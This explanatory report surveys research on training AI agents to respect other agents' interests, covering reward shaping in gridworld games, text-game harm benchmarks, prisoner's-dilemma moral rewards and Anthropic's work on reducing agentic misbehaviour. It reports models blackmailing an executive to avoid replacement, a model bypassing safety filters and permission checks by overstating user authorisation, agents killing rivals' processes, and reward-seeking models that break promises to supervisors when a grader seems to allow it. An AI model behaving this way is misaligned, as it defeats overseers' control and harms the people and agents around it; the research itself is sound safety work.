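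Guilt worked better in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned, and the group earned a lot without relying on fines. But this required many guilty agents, because selfish ones could stay in the orchard and eat while the others worked.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used *social value orientation*, an idea from psychology that describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They represent it as an angle:

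angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).

An agent loses points when the actual angle differs from its target. The target is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for one that aims for equal rewards, and 90° for a pure altruist. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, five at a time, in Cleanup and in a harvest game with the same kind of fining beam.

| Population | Total reward, harvest | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality, harvest | Equality, Cleanup |
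|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | −10 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| All equal-minded (45°) | 666 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 564 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Equality is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent gets everything. Populations of pure altruists were very unequal, because most agents let a few others collect the apples. Mixed populations with a high average angle shared the rewards much more evenly and did far better in Cleanup.

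Early in training, selfish agents fined each other so often that their total rewards were negative. They soon learned to stop, because an agent lost a point each time it fined another and gained nothing, but they still didn't learn to cooperate. Agents can therefore stop attacking without starting to care about each other. McKee and colleagues found that agents with higher angles kept farther apart and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, but they didn't report how beam use varied with the angle, so we can't tell whether more altruistic agents attacked less.

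The angle has a similar weakness to envy because it depends on the ratio of rewards, not their size. If an agent aiming for 45° has 20 points and the others average 40, it could reach its target by destroying half of what they have. Psychologists also recognise a competitive orientation, which *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes as maximising the difference between one's own outcome and other people's. With two agents, that is a zero-sum score, so it rewards removing the other agent.

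### Harmful agents and exploiters

An objective that protects every agent also protects agents that should be stopped. Suppose a malicious program would gain 60 points by running and make three users lose 40 points each. A security agent that gives weight to the program's score but ignores the users has a reason to leave the program alone. If it gives the program and each user a weight of 0.5, stopping the program subtracts 30 points from its objective but prevents a loss of 60, so it should act. Counting the users' losses solves this case without labeling the program as malicious, as long as the agent estimates those losses correctly. The same calculation could lead it to shut down a legitimate program whose benefits it had underestimated.

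Exploiters are harder to deal with. If the neighbour stands to lose 60 jobs and the robot gives that loss a weight of 0.5, removal increases the robot's reward only when the neighbour's interference takes more than 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 jobs from it. A neighbour that knew this could raise its interference from 30 jobs to 34 without being removed. If it arranged its work to have 100 jobs to lose, it could take almost 55. An agent that reported its own losses would also have a reason to exaggerate them.

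The designer could lower the weight when the neighbour interferes on purpose, but the robot would then have to tell deliberate interference from an accident. Claude agents on a shared computer were quick to assume bad intent in each other. A limited response is less dangerous when the robot gets this wrong. The beam in Harvest let agents penalize overeating without removing the overeater from the game, so an agent penalized by mistake lost only 50 points.

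## Training experiments with language models

In a gridworld, a program can read every agent's score and include it directly in the objective. When a language model sends an email or ends a process, there is usually no score for the effect on others, so researchers train with labels, rules or written examples instead. If the model behaves better after training, it may have learned something about other agents or only about the test.

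### Text games that reward harm

In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Labels mark the actions that involve killing, deception, theft and other harms, so researchers can compare how well an agent plays with how much harm it does. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on ten of the games. It reports killing on a scale where an agent that picks its actions at random scores 100.

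| Agent | Game points | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained for points with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 102 |
| Trained for points, half steered by a harm classifier | 15.6 | 101 |
| Harm classifier alone | 11.9 | 50 |
| Llama 2 7B, a language model without game training | 12.8 | 81 |

The artificial conscience is a second model that rates each action for harm during training. If the rating is above a threshold, the method subtracts a penalty from the action's estimated value. The penalty removed nearly all the extra killing, and the agent lost only 7% of its points, so most of that killing wasn't needed for a high score. But the agent still killed about as often as one that ignored the story.

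Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent as it is and adjusts its choices during play:

chance of an action = (1 − α) × trained agent's probability + α × classifier's probability.

α can be changed at any time without retraining the agent. But when α is 1, the trained agent has no influence on the choice of action, and the score falls to that of random play. With α at one half, the agent killed about as often as the agent with the conscience and earned far fewer points. It did do better on some other harms, such as deception.

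These figures are weaker evidence about removal than they look. The benchmark adds up harms over a whole playthrough, so an agent that gets further in a story has more chances to kill someone. This may explain part of the increase, since the agent trained for points also caused more of every other harm that Mujtaba and colleagues measured. The benchmark also counts a killing whether or not the victim was in the agent's way. To test whether agents kill people for being obstacles, researchers could write two versions of each scene, with the victim blocking a reward in only one.

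### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) wrote moral rules directly into the reward. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small language model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other gets nothing. They labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" in the prompt to keep the model from repeating what people have written about the game.

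The model's opponent copied whatever the model had done in the round before.

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated | To keep this rule almost every time, and to cooperate generally |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Its own points, with the −3 penalty | To use both moves, but not to defect against a cooperator |

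The selfish model earned fewer points than it could have by cooperating. Against an opponent that copies its moves, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, while steady defection soon earns only 1. When Tennant and colleagues switched a selfish model to either of the purely moral rewards halfway through training, it defected much less.

The rule in the second row protects only players who have just cooperated. A constraining agent has often just interfered, so a cleaning robot with this rule could still disable the robot that keeps tipping dirt on the floor. Adding both players' points together gives an uncooperative player more protection, but the model then needs information about the other player's points.

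Tennant and colleagues also tested the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the moves. The model trained on the rule still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model trained on total points cooperated practically every time. Cooperating had raised the total in the training game, and the model kept the habit even in a game where the players would have earned more in total by defecting.

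Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned to favour particular words. They behaved differently when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2". They also tended to choose in the same pattern when a prompt used those words but described no payoffs. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to establish that the moral lesson generalises. It makes a related complaint about a project that trained models on examples of good choices in such games. (*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training of this kind, in which GPT-4o learned from the calculated choices of a selfish or a moral player.)

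*Pedagogical Games* reports a more demanding test, in which a language model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to the games. This happened only after training on public goods games, where each player decides how much to give to a fund that benefits everyone. Training on two-player games of reciprocity, like Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, didn't carry over, possibly because a player can do well in them by copying its partner, without having to consider a group as it must in a public goods game. The games also had to be about as complex as the model could handle. The 35% is the best result, so the usual benefit was presumably smaller.

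### Representing others like oneself

Self-other overlap training acts directly on a model's internal activity, whereas reward-based training targets the model's choices without specifying how it produces them internally. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) run a model on two similar prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, and train it to make its internal activity on the two more alike. They hope that a model that represents others much as it represents itself will be less likely to deceive them.

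Training three models five times each took only about 65 minutes in total. The researchers tested each trained version on 250 examples based on a scenario in which a model can deceive someone. Even a large drop in lying on these examples would not show whether the models had become less likely to remove other agents, because an agent can lock out a rival without lying to it.

More overlap might not help. An agent on a shared computer has to track which files and processes belong to whom, and blurring that distinction could cause more mistakes. The effect also depends on how the agent treats itself. Some of OpenAI's agents on the cybersecurity test were willing to end their own runs for the group, and an agent that treats its own process as expendable might treat others' processes the same way.

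Researchers can also penalise deception itself. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes using a reward based on a measure of deception to train Llama-3.1-8B on conversations about housing. Deception fell by 77.6% compared with the standard version of the model, without much loss in task performance. But the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kind of conversation, so its honesty may not extend far beyond housing.

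### Teaching reasons as well as refusals

Anthropic changed how it trained Claude because models in its tests had blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe these changes in *Teaching Claude Why* and try to separate their effects. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training, then averaged how often each copy did something harmful in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 had finished its initial training on human writing before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario couldn't have been in that training data.

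| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, meaning words or parts of words) | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example shows an assistant refusing a tempting but harmful act. Some of these acts, such as sabotaging a rival AI, are very close to the subject of this report. Training on these examples helped surprisingly little. To produce the better examples, the researchers gave the model additional instructions, such as to act openly and leave the final decision to people, then deleted those instructions before training. The resulting examples more often explained why the harmful act was wrong.

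The last row is the most useful for judging whether the lesson generalises. In the advice examples, a *user* could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting round oversight. Claude only discusses the problem with them, has no tools, and faces no threat of replacement. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than demonstrations. Their comparisons support this but also suggest that mentioning ethics isn't enough. Claude drafted the advice under instructions to respect its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of Claude's values, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of harmful acts rose from about 1% to 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training. The unrevised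 drafts presumably contained ethical reasoning too, so most of the difference came from something about the quality of the rewritten answers, which the experiment doesn't identify.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories focused on blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. A large collection of both cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than in the table because these models were at an earlier stage of training and the figure covers blackmail alone.)

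The stories were meant to change what the model expects an AI character to do. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Both results fit the idea that the model was role-playing.

### Unfamiliar situations

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very unlike those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. These two production models also differ in other ways, so the copies of Sonnet 4 provide a cleaner comparison. All of the copies learned to pass the tests, but the one trained on advice did better on a broad automated audit than those trained on scenarios like the tests.

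A developer that trains a model directly on a test can lose a way of detecting the problem without solving much of it.

The newer methods haven't removed the problem everywhere. For example, Lynch and colleagues found mislabelling in Claude Mythos Preview. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 in its automated audit, though better than Mythos 5. The three tests in Kutasov and colleagues' table also don't measure how a model treats an AI rival. Newer Claude models made peace more often when they shared a computer, but they differ from older ones in too many ways to attribute this to any one kind of training.

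OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios, and reported improvements on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, using their own scenarios because OpenAI's details were unavailable. The trained model improved in subject areas that the training had left out, and was less likely to behave badly when assigned a harmful persona. The effects on two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

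### What practice on hard tasks rewards

Developers also train language models on difficult problems with checkable answers, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. The model earns a reward when it succeeds, which includes getting past anything that blocked its way. The reward is usually the same whether the obstacle was a bug, a permission check or somebody else's process.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such training can spread behaviour that nobody meant to reward. They derive the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, where each attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, it is

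change in how common a trait is = covariance of reward and trait / average reward.

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait receive more reward on average than attempts without it. Suppose a model kills an unfamiliar process in 20% of its attempts. If those attempts succeed 70% of the time and the others 40%, the average reward is 0.46 and the covariance is 0.048. After one round of this idealised training, the model kills processes in about 30% of attempts. Real training also raises this rate, but in smaller steps.

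Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't help the model succeed. Suppose half the attempts are persistent, and only persistence affects the success rate, raising it from 40% to 70%. If the model kills a process in 30% of persistent attempts and 10% of the rest, the overall rate is again 20%. One round of training raises it to nearly 23%, because training favors persistence and the model kills processes more often in persistent attempts. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*, and found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training.

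A rising rate of killings doesn't show whether they help the agent succeed or are reinforced only because they occur in attempts that would have succeeded anyway. Rerunning the same attempts with the kill command disabled would help distinguish the two. If success rates stayed the same, the killings weren't contributing to success.

It is harder to say how much this pressure contributed to the misbehaviour of real models. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's blackmail largely to gaps in its safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations without tools. They doubt that practice on other tasks caused it, partly because even a model trained without their special documents behaved better as reinforcement learning went on. But that experiment used environments chosen to teach harmlessness, so it didn't test the effect of long training on hard programming tasks. They also say their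 methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 in the kind of misbehaviour that pressure from hard tasks would produce. The model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, as with Mythos 5, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

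### Models that look for the grader

Training can also teach a model to work out what earns a reward and then do that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from *reward-hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A model that refrains from faking a test result because a grader would probably notice is behaving well, but it is still reward-seeking.

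It is hard to test whether a reward-seeking agent will spare its rivals. The agent might leave a colleague's account alone if it thought a grader would read the logs, but lock the colleague out if it thought the grader would look only at the finished work.

In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to measure this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while OpenAI's leaders want ordinary loops. The other reads the reverse. The measure is

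grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the grader wants loops.

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with OpenAI's leaders would have a negative gap. The disagreement between the two authorities matters because a model that read only about the grader's taste might assume everyone shared it.

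The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed near zero, so the later versions probably hadn't just become more responsive to whatever they read.

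The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the job without it. The late version's choice to keep or break the promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. The restriction is a form of oversight, so the test is fairly close to the question of when an agent will bypass an overseer.

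To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. The trained version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

The o3 result comes from one training run, and the first attempt to repeat it in another model didn't find the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its result means that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always make a model seek reward, and nobody has yet isolated what determines whether it does. It doesn't refute the o3 result, since the two models were trained differently.

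*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model makes 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over 10 tasks. A trick that works on only one task can be reinforced about 1,000 times, while the habit of asking what earns the reward can be reinforced all 10,000 times. With 1,000 tasks, each trick can be reinforced only about 10 times, but the general habit can still be reinforced 10,000 times. Even a model that rarely asks this question at first could come to rely on it.

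*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), a paper by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that variety made safety training generalise better. When they added unneeded tools and more complicated instructions to simple conversations about harmful requests, Claude's behaviour on the blackmail-style tests improved faster. Both can be right, because training on varied tasks reinforces whatever earns a reward in all of them. That may be respect for other people's interests if every task rewards it, or close attention to the grader if that is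 all the tasks have in common.

### Training among other agents

A model trained alone in a private workspace has little reason to learn to check whose process it is about to kill. An unfamiliar process there is probably left over from the model's own earlier work, and ending it harms nobody. But killing unfamiliar processes is dangerous on a shared machine. Training would need to include both leftover processes and processes that belong to someone else, so that a model does better when it checks whose they are.

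Training a model alongside other agents wouldn't be enough to teach it to leave them alone. In the game Gathering, agents that trained together learned to shoot each other, and Anthropic blamed the threats and cartels in its simulated business competition partly on training for business. The reward would also have to penalize damage to the other agent's work, including damage that only its owner would notice. The training would need to include some agents that should be stopped, or the model might learn to leave a malicious program running. It should also include agents from other developers, not only copies of the same model.

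A model also needs practice at asking a person to settle a conflict. If waiting for an answer always lowers the model's reward during training, it will learn to settle the conflict itself.

A few experiments have trained language models together. Tennant and colleagues let two copies of Gemma learn the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The results resembled those against the fixed opponent, with slightly more defection when the reward was the total score or combined the model's own points with the penalty. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained groups of models with rewards from a public goods game in which players act in turn. The groups did better than single models on reasoning, mathematics and programming. However, Liang and colleagues judged the groups by their answers, so a teammate that helped with the answer wasn't an obstacle.

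Neither game lets a player remove another, so neither can teach a model not to. A more direct experiment would train three copies of a model on the same programming tasks. The first would train alone, the second would share a computer with agents whose losses didn't affect its reward, and the third would share a computer with agents whose losses did. The researchers would then put each copy on an unfamiliar system where a stranger's program slowed it down. If the second copy attacked the program more than the first did, training among rivals had taught it to attack. If the third attacked less than the second, counting the other agents' losses had helped. The comparison would be more convincing if the copies behaved the same way when they believed no grader would see what happened to the program.
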